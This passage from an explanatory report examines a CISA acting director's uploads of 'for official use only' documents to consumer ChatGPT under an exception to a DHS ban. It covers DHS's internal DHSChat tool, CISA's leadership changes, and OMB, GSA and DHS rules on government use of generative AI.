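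The Senate confirmed Mullin later that month by 54 votes to 45. Around the same time, DHS cleared the staff who had arranged Gottumukkala's polygraph and dropped its case against them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026). An official said seven employees had been under investigation. The department said only that it had handled the matter internally. The investigation had begun the previous August and ended within about a month of Gottumukkala's departure.

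When India-West reported Gottumukkala's move in early March, DHS's website did not list his new post and his responsibilities were unclear. The department said he would work on cutting costs as "director of strategic implementation," but the job may have involved little work. Noem had given him each of his government jobs since 2024, so he lost his patron within about a month of starting the new one. Nothing published since shows whether he stayed at DHS under Mullin.

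### CISA's leadership since February

Plankey left a role at the Coast Guard to satisfy a Republican senator who was blocking his nomination, but withdrew in April. In June Mullin said that a likely replacement had met the president and that a nomination was coming soon. Starks (2026) reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that there was still no nominee by the start of November. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that nobody in the White House wanted to mention CISA to the president.

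Andersen won over people who had despaired of the agency. Garbarino said he would gladly support Andersen's nomination. Thompson said Andersen had brought "much-needed stability" after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership". John Zangardi, a former chief information officer of DHS, thought morale had recovered. Their praise suggests that Gottumukkala was part of the problem at CISA and not just a scapegoat for the cuts, since Andersen inherited the same depleted workforce. But Andersen also had an easier job. Mullin promised in June to refill about 600 jobs, and by September CISA had around 250 recruits waiting for security clearances, as Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. Gottumukkala had asked for more hiring but spent most of his tenure overseeing departures.

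The Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits how long Andersen can stay. An acting official can generally serve for 210 days, and the count restarts if the president's nominee withdraws. Plankey withdrew in April, so Andersen's time was due to run out in November at the latest. The limit does not apply while the Senate is considering a nominee, so Montgomery thought the simplest way to keep Andersen was to nominate somebody else.

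Trump did so within days, choosing Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. Whether this extends Andersen's term is debatable. The act allows acting service during a "first or second nomination", and Trump had already nominated Plankey twice, so on a strict reading a third nomination for the same vacancy does not extend it. Several people told Starks that the administration was also considering changing Andersen's title to "senior official performing the duties of" the director, which would allow Andersen to do most of the work without formally holding the acting post.

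At his confirmation hearing on 19 November, LoSapio promised senators an analysis of the gaps the cuts had left but gave only general answers about how he would fill them, according to *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026). He also denied that the Capitol had been attacked on 6 January 2021, and Senators Ron Wyden and Thom Tillis said they would place holds on his nomination. If the Senate does not vote before the new Congress meets in January, Trump will probably have to nominate him again, and the homeland security committee will by then have a Democratic chair, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire.

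Andersen was still CISA's acting director at the time of the hearing, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026). Nobody is known to have replaced him by early December.

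## The DHS rules on ChatGPT and the exception to them

Gottumukkala joined CISA on 16 May 2025, the same month DHS shut off staff access to commercial chatbots. For the previous year and a half, DHS had encouraged staff to use them with public information. The ban was probably only a few weeks old when he asked for and got an exception. DHS had also built its own chatbot for the kind of document he uploaded.

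### Public information only

Eric Hysen, then chief information officer of DHS, signed the department's first policy on commercial generative AI on 24 October 2023. He wrote that DHS "must enable and encourage" staff to use such tools responsibly, and promised a list of conditionally approved tools "for use on open-source information only", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*. Open-source information here means anything the public can already get. The early list included ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. In November, DHS (2023) published a privacy assessment of the approved tools.

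According to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), a public list of the department's AI projects, staff could use these tools to write first drafts for a person to review, research open-source information, and prepare for meetings and events. Preparing for meetings was a weak point in the policy because much of what a senior official reads beforehand is not public. Someone could start with a news article, add an internal agenda to get a better summary, and break the rule without noticing. The policy depended on employees judging every piece of text before they pasted it in. In early 2025 the DHS inspector general criticised how the department approved these tools, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

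The limit to public information did not apply to DHSChat, which the department launched in December 2024. Boyce wrote that it used the same AI technology as the commercial tools but ran in a secure environment, so staff could use it with non-public data. Privacy, civil rights and cybersecurity specialists from across the department helped develop it, according to Government Executive's *DHS launches internal GenAI chatbot to leverage non-public data*.

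DHS was cautious at first. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, said the department's new chatbot for staff was at an early stage and would probably have flaws. The department planned to keep it away from Social Security numbers, medical records and refugees' personal information, according to Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff* (2024).

### The cut-off in May 2025

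In May 2025 McCord, the department's chief information officer under Noem, issued a memo that withdrew the approvals and told DHS's agencies to restrict commercial tools. Reuters' *Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025) cited two anonymous sources who said DHS had abruptly ended access to all commercial AI tools because it suspected workers of improperly using them with sensitive data. InnovationAus' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns* carried the Reuters story, including this passage. DHS did not answer Reuters' questions.

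Reuters's account relies on only two anonymous sources, and DHS may simply have wanted everyone to use DHSChat, but the timing fits Reuters's account better. In a planned switch, the department would presumably have made the new tool available before removing the old ones. The Coast Guard, one of the largest parts of DHS, didn't open DHSChat to all its members until late June.

Reuters published its story on 23 May, so the cut-off came no later than a week after Gottumukkala's first day. If the sources were right, CISA then made an exception to a ban that DHS had introduced because staff were putting sensitive material into chatbots. Whoever approved the exception had an obvious reason to spell out what Gottumukkala could not upload. One of Politico's four officials said McCord was also involved in the department's response to the uploads.

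### The approved tool for FOUO documents

On 25 June 2025 the Coast Guard told its members to stop using commercial chatbots for work immediately and to cancel any subscriptions. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) listed three federal tools they could use instead: DHSChat, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT. Murray wrote that members could use DHSChat with "for official use only" (FOUO) material, personal information, law enforcement material and sensitive security information, and could upload up to 20 documents to it.

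Gottumukkala was still using public ChatGPT about three weeks later, according to CISA's own dates. DHS had an approved tool for FOUO documents while he was uploading them to an unapproved one. This is the most damaging fact about the uploads, because it means he can't argue that his only alternative to ChatGPT was doing the work by hand. He may have preferred ChatGPT because it was familiar or gave better answers, which would explain using it for public material but would not justify uploading FOUO documents.

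It is less certain that CISA's staff had DHSChat by then. Neither Boyce nor Government Executive named the ten operating agencies in its launch. The best evidence comes from after the cut-off. Reuters reported in May that DHS staff could still use the internal tool, and ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, later wrote that the department's employees were approved to use it. Neither mentioned any agency that lacked it. In November 2025 Costello told a conference that CISA had first used AI for back-office work and to summarise documents, according to MeriTalk reporter Hansen. Those are typical uses of DHSChat, but Hansen does not quote him naming the tool.

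CISA probably had DHSChat by mid-July 2025, though perhaps not when Gottumukkala first asked for ChatGPT. Even if most of its staff were still waiting, the acting director could surely have asked for a DHSChat account, which would have been a smaller request than an exception to a department-wide ban. DHS could settle the timing by publishing the date CISA's staff got access.

### One document and three chatbots

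Suppose a CISA official in July 2025 wants a summary of a ten-page draft contract for scanning software. The draft names the product, the price and the systems it will cover, and is marked FOUO.

If the official uploads the contract to public ChatGPT, it goes to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI can keep it there, and that summer could do so even after the user deleted it. OpenAI may also train its models on the contract unless the user has turned that off. Hysen's policy would have forbidden the upload even when ChatGPT was an approved tool, because the contract is not public. McCord's memo then withdrew the approval. An exception to the block would not override the department's older rules on FOUO material. After the upload, the department has lost control of the contract, though another user is very unlikely ever to see it. Ross Coffman, a retired general who runs an AI company, exaggerated when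 he told ClearanceJobs that information put into commercial models "becomes accessible to all".

A file uploaded to DHSChat stays in the department's secure environment, and DHS keeps it. The Coast Guard's guidance clearly allows users to upload documents marked FOUO. For controlled unclassified information, the newer label, Murray limited uploads to material with "no special designations". A file that included competitors' sealed bids might therefore need separate permission, because procurement law protects those bids. Users must accept rules of behaviour before they start. They can save their chats and share a workspace with up to ten colleagues, so the official would still need to check that each of them had a reason to see the contract.

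A file uploaded to a government version of ChatGPT still goes to an outside company, but under a contract with the agency, and OpenAI does not train on it by default. The agency's administrators can generally set how long the service keeps conversations. The service needs authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, and each department decides what its staff may enter.

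A government version of ChatGPT is not necessarily approved for every government document. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made ChatGPT available to all its divisions but barred staff from entering procurement-sensitive or controlled unclassified information, so an HHS employee could not upload the draft contract.

This option was probably unavailable at DHS in July 2025 anyway, since Reuters described the cut-off as covering all commercial AI tools. Other departments have since gone further with it. The Department of the Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) dates from the week after Politico's story, though such an assessment would normally take longer than a week to prepare. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's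 advanced models have gone live for government use*). The next month the company agreed to waive governments' usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halve their usage charges (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). Federal employees whose departments have adopted the government version now have less reason to use the consumer one than Gottumukkala had.

### The exception as a control

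CISA has good reasons to make some exceptions. It advises other agencies and companies on security, and some of its staff may need to test the chatbots those organisations use. They can do that with public or invented documents. The block was still useful with a few exceptions, as long as somebody controlled who got them and what they covered.

The staff who handled Gottumukkala's request could hardly assess their own boss's case as they would anyone else's, even if he put no pressure on them. It would have been better to send any request from an agency head to McCord's office at DHS headquarters, which had imposed the ban and did not answer to CISA. Headquarters may have approved this request, since McCarthy spoke of "DHS controls".

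One official said Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand". CISA replied that the exception was "granted to some employees", which Hansen's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception* also reported. Both statements can be true, since he could have pressed reluctant staff for an exception that a few colleagues already had. The staff may have been reluctant because those colleagues had a technical reason for it and he did not.

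In the polygraph affair, CISA staff refused Gottumukkala's first request for another agency's intelligence, but he asked again and got conditional approval. Something roughly similar may have happened with ChatGPT, though the published accounts do not mention a refusal.

Costello, whose office handled the request, does not seem to have been hostile to AI. In November 2025, three months after he met with Gottumukkala about the uploads, he said he felt "a lot of freedom right now to experiment, fail fast". He was speaking in public and still worked for Gottumukkala, so he was unlikely to complain. But if his office was generally open to new tools, any reluctance it showed was probably about this request.

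The written terms of such an exception can be short. They should name the user and the task, and allow only public information to be entered. If the task requires a non-public document, someone responsible for that document should approve its use separately. The account should have training turned off. The block should return automatically on a set date, so that nobody has to tell the acting director to stop using ChatGPT. CISA says his exception was temporary, which at least partly meets this last condition.

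Alerts should also go to someone outside the agency. Otherwise, an analyst who sees an alert about the agency's head has to report it to that person's subordinates.

Software that inspects outgoing files can stop an upload if its operators have set it to block files rather than just warn about them. Once a file has reached OpenAI, an alert can only start the clean-up. Security staff can work out what the file contained, cut off further access, ask OpenAI to delete it and warn any contractor whose prices or products it named, but they cannot be certain that nobody will ever read it.

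CISA could have allowed Gottumukkala to use ChatGPT while still blocking documents like these. Software could easily have searched his uploads for the fixed phrase "for official use only" and rejected any file that contained it, though it might have missed a scanned page or text he had copied without the marking. According to ClearanceJobs, citing Politico, DHS configures most of its AI tools to stop documents from leaving federal networks. The exception gave Gottumukkala a tool without that protection, and the sensors were a poor substitute if they only recorded what he did.

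### What DHS changed in 2026

Neither DHS nor CISA is known to have changed its rules on ChatGPT because of the uploads. The department continued to build its own tools. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has been developing STELLA, a platform meant to give its developers access to language models inside the agency's secure cloud, with logging and security checks. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* that ICE had expected a first release in the summer but was still settling the design and choosing models in September.

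*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek immediately, partly because it sends data to servers in China. Like the objection to Gottumukkala's uploads, the order concerns government data going to a company's servers. But DeepSeek's servers are in a rival country, and the order also cited possible malware.

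The change most relevant to exceptions came in the revised Directive 139-08, the department's general rules on buying and using AI. The Biden administration issued the first version in its last days, FedScoop reported, and the revision took effect in September 2026. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the revision is mostly similar but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

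Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that nobody independent has to review a waiver, that DHS need not tell Congress or the public about it, and that it never has to expire. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thought any competent chief AI officer could find a justification for a waiver. Both worried mainly about surveillance, because the rules the officer can waive include the directive's ban on improper mass monitoring.

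Their criticism applies to chatbots too. If a future head of CISA needed a waiver under the directive, at least someone at headquarters would decide, rather than a subordinate. But the waiver could be open-ended, whereas CISA says the exception it gave Gottumukkala was temporary. It is also unclear whether a request like his would need a waiver, because McCord banned commercial chatbots in a separate memo.

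## Whether the episode changed federal rules on generative AI

No government-wide rule on generative AI is known to have changed because of Gottumukkala's uploads. The main rules were almost ten months old when Politico published its story, and they already called for agencies to decide what staff could do with chatbots. Federal bodies issued a lot of AI guidance later in 2026, but none of it is known to cite him.

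### What was in force

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for federal agencies, issued two memos on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 mainly directs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI" and to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks". The White House's fact sheet on both memos, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, redefines agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". McCarthy was therefore right that the president's policy favoured using AI, but M-25-21 also called for limits.

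OMB wrote that each agency "should develop a policy that sets the terms for acceptable use" of generative AI within 270 days, with adequate safeguards and oversight. The deadline was 29 December 2025, more than four months after the August alerts and four weeks before Politico's story. "Should" is weaker than the "must" that OMB used for neighbouring duties, such as updating cybersecurity policies by the same date. The wording is confusing because the item appears in a list of things that agency heads "must" do. OMB left the policy's content to each agency and did not say whether to allow consumer chatbots.

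The memo has strict rules on exceptions, but only for "high-impact" AI. A chief AI officer who waives a safeguard for such a system has to justify it in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency has to publish a summary. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, for instance on people's rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on "information marked as sensitive or classified", but typing an FOUO document into a chatbot doesn't meet it by itself, because the effect has to come from a decision based on the AI's output. Asking ChatGPT to summarise a contract would rarely qualify, so CISA almost certainly had no duty under the memo to tell OMB about Gottumukkala's exception.

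### Why a contract rule does not protect a consumer account

In M-25-22, OMB told agencies to ensure that their contracts "permanently prohibit" vendors from using non-public data that an agency enters, or the results it gets back, to train publicly or commercially available AI, unless the agency explicitly consents. Vendors may collect and keep agency data only when "reasonably necessary to serve the intended purposes of the contract".

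OMB tells agencies to write these protections into their contracts, which then bind the vendors. OMB's memos govern agencies, and binding private companies usually requires a provision in procurement regulations, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

Someone who opens a consumer ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's ordinary terms, not an agency contract that bans training on uploaded files. Whether OpenAI can train on those files therefore depends on the user's settings. OMB's rule would apply if an official pasted a draft contract into a version of ChatGPT bought by the agency, but not if the official pasted it into a consumer account.

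M-25-22 covers products that people use mainly for their AI, such as ChatGPT, but not common commercial software in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. If CISA had bought ChatGPT under a new contract, the ban would have applied. Even then, it would have come too late for Gottumukkala's uploads, because the memo applies only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after its release, and to later renewals of older contracts.

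M-25-21 covers AI that agencies use as well as AI they acquire, so it applied to work done in a consumer account. For ordinary uses, however, it relied on each agency to write and enforce its own limits. DHS had done so, and its limits were stricter than anything in the memo.

### The Democrats' letter of April 2025

The argument about government data in unapproved AI tools began well before the uploads. On 16 April 2025, 48 House Democrats wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Beyer (2025), they asked Vought to "immediately terminate any use of AI systems" that lacked security approval from FedRAMP or an equivalent procedure.

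The signatories relied on press reports that a DOGE employee, who also worked for Elon Musk's company SpaceX, had built an assistant for colleagues on a model from Musk's AI company and hosted it on a personal website. DOGE had also reportedly used AI to analyse emails from much of the federal workforce and to process Department of Education records that included personal and financial information. If those reports were right, these uses involved far more sensitive data than the few contracting papers Gottumukkala uploaded.

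Their general objection applies equally to Gottumukkala. They wrote that feeding sensitive data into an AI system without proper protections "puts it into the possession of a system's operator". They also asked how the administration would stop AI companies from training on what officials typed, which is one of the main questions about his ChatGPT account. But much of the letter concerned Musk's conflicts of interest, and nobody has suggested that Gottumukkala had a financial reason to prefer OpenAI.

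The Democrats wanted to know whether each new tool was on a list of technologies that CISA or its Pentagon counterpart had authorised. Within three months, CISA's acting director was using ChatGPT, which the agency blocked for most staff. The consumer version had no FedRAMP approval, so the rule the Democrats wanted would have barred it unless CISA's exception counted as an equivalent procedure.

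They gave Vought until 25 April to answer. Nextgov's *House Dems demand DOGE ‘immediately terminate’ unauthorized AI use* adds that Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico, one of the letter's three organisers, had already introduced a resolution to make the administration release documents on DOGE's use of AI. Democrats were then in the minority and could not force the administration to comply.

### What people wanted to change

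Commentators on the uploads suggested several remedies, but few described an actual rule. The simplest was to keep consumer tools off government networks. CISA stood by its default block, as McCarthy told MeriTalk, and Paterson of Harmonic Security told ITPro that the case showed "the need for urgent controls". Wearn of Mimecast warned that once someone puts a document into a public model, "control is lost in seconds", but a block can act before that happens. According to ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026), published a week after the story, many agencies still limited or banned public AI tools while demand for them grew.

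That demand is the main problem with blocking. Butler (2026), writing for Thomson Reuters, reported in July that 27% of government professionals used AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned, and called for "governance, not prohibition". Thomson Reuters sells AI software to governments, and the figure includes people who used unapproved tools without entering anything sensitive. Still, it suggests that some staff will use AI tools despite a ban. CISA weakened its own ban in a different way, by exempting its acting director.

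Another remedy is to give staff approved chatbots good enough that they don't look for others. Wearn told ITPro that unapproved use was growing "because people are under pressure to move faster". Better approved tools would relieve some of that pressure. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has taken this approach. Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that more than 70% of OPM's staff already used large language models by September, and that the agency gave staff access to four AI tools.

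Gottumukkala's case is the best argument against relying on approved tools. DHS had a chatbot approved for "for official use only" documents, and he could probably have used it, but he used ChatGPT anyway. Bloomberg Law similarly noted that officials in companies and government keep turning to public tools even though versions for organisations are now common. Approved tools would probably reduce uploads like his, but people who prefer the public version would still need a reason not to use it.

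Critics also objected to special treatment for senior officials. Breen wrote that Gottumukkala's exception had become "the core of the controversy". In his September opinion article for TechRepublic, Freestone wanted more control over what happens after an approval. According to his TechRepublic author page, *Tim Freestone*, he is chief strategy officer at Kiteworks, a company that sells data-security products. He therefore has a commercial interest in the problem he describes.

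Neither writer drafted a rule for exceptions, but the government already has two it could adapt. OMB could apply its procedure for high-impact waivers to any exception that lets an official use a blocked chatbot. The department's chief AI officer would then have to justify the exception in writing, and OMB would learn of it within a month.

The other model is DHS's order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Johnson reported that an agency that wants an exception must apply 60 days in advance and give a "compelling justification", such as being unable to carry out a critical function without it. If Gottumukkala had applied for ChatGPT under the same terms on 16 May 2025, the day he started at CISA, the 60 days would have ended on 15 July, about when CISA says he stopped using it.

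A two-month wait is reasonable for software that DHS considers a national security threat, but would be excessive for a chatbot that an employee wants to test on public documents. The wait might even encourage employees to use their own phones. OMB's waiver procedure would be less of a burden, but it works only if headquarters is willing to refuse a senior official. DHS left Gottumukkala in his post for six months after the alerts, so it might not have refused him.

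Public Citizen also blamed failures of procurement, which suggests reforming how agencies buy AI. Such reform would help staff who use the tools their agencies buy, but CISA is not known to have bought anything in this case. Gottumukkala put the files into a consumer account, which a better contract with OpenAI would not have covered. Procurement reform would have helped only indirectly, by giving him access to a government version of ChatGPT, which he might also have ignored.

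### Official documents that cite the uploads

Apart from CISA's own statements, the only official documents known to refer to the uploads are Grassley's two letters of 2026. In February he cited Politico's 27 January report in his footnotes, and in June he mentioned the allegations in his letter about the GitHub exposure. He asked CISA for information in both letters but did not propose a new rule for other agencies in either.

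No bill is known to mention the case. The CISA bill that House Democrats introduced in September dealt with the agency's staffing. Members did not ask Gottumukkala about ChatGPT at the February appropriations hearing. In March, five Democrats asked two inspectors general to investigate him, but their request did not mention ChatGPT. No inspector general is known to have examined the uploads.

OMB is not known to have cited the uploads either. Its last AI memo before the story, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), implements an executive order against "woke AI".

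### Changes that came later

The first place to look for the episode's influence is probably a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. GSA published the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, less than six weeks after Politico's story. It covered how AI vendors should handle government data.

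But the clause clearly originated elsewhere. GSA issued it under M-25-22, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), an article from the law firm Burr & Forman, notes that the draft came after the government's "very public breakup" with the AI company Anthropic. That dispute is a more plausible immediate trigger than Gottumukkala's uploads because it concerned the terms on which a company supplies AI to the government.

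GSA revised the clause after two rounds of public comment and issued it in late September as a policy that its contracting officers could use immediately. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the policy applies only when the government is buying AI. The policy therefore has the same gap as M-25-22 and would not have covered Gottumukkala's account.

One provision comes close to the concern about his documents. The clause defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or hints at its non-public activities. An official's questions to a chatbot about a security contract might well qualify. Will did not connect the definition with Gottumukkala, but noted that it resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University,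 proposed at a GSA listening session in July. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, argued during the consultation that "obligations should follow the data". The clause GSA issued is consistent with that, because it applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, whereas the June draft applied to them based on their roles. The clause still does not cover data that an official sends to a company outside any contract.

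The DeepSeek order is closer to the uploads in substance. Mullin signed it on 26 June, and DHS published it in October. He warned that typing prompts into DeepSeek "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to the Chinese government, and encouraged agencies to monitor their outgoing traffic while they removed the software. Johnson noted that some of the order's privacy concerns could also apply to American models, but Mullin did not extend the ban to them. The order followed a review by the Federal Acquisition Security Council under a law on supply-chain risks. By then, DHS had been blocking ChatGPT for its own staff for more than a year, so it probably did not need Gottumukkala's example to recognize the danger.

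The closest watchdog report is *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance*, which GAO, Congress's audit agency, published in March 2026. It asks OMB to improve its AI guidance, but it concerns personal privacy, not contracting papers, and GAO drew on a panel of experts. The timing also makes it unlikely that the episode influenced the report. GAO tends to number its reviews in the order it opens them, and this one's number is only 28 higher than that of a 2025 report on generative AI, which suggests that GAO opened the two reviews close together. In the earlier report, officials had already told GAO that they struggled to keep their acceptable-use policies up to date.

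Other guidance has even less to do with the case. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) appeared in February, only weeks after OMB's deadline for such policies. Interior says the policy complements M-25-21 and three of the department's own documents, though its ban on entering procurement-sensitive material makes it resemble a response to the uploads. In August the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explained how to decide whether material such as prompts and outputs counts as federal records, but expressly left security and AI governance to others. A week later OPM made it easier for agencies to use AI in hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

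The officials who wrote these documents may still have had Gottumukkala in mind, and agencies may have cancelled exceptions for their own senior staff. Agencies seldom publish internal memos about such changes, so the lack of citations is better evidence about government-wide rules than about what individual agencies did.

There are also good reasons why the case might have changed little. DHS already prohibited what Gottumukkala reportedly did, so a new ban would have repeated the old one. He left CISA within a month of the story, which removed the most obvious reason to act. The White House also wanted agencies to use more AI. OMB's rules let an agency exempt its own head from a chatbot block without telling anyone outside the department. This was the clearest gap in the rules, and OMB is not known to have considered closing it.
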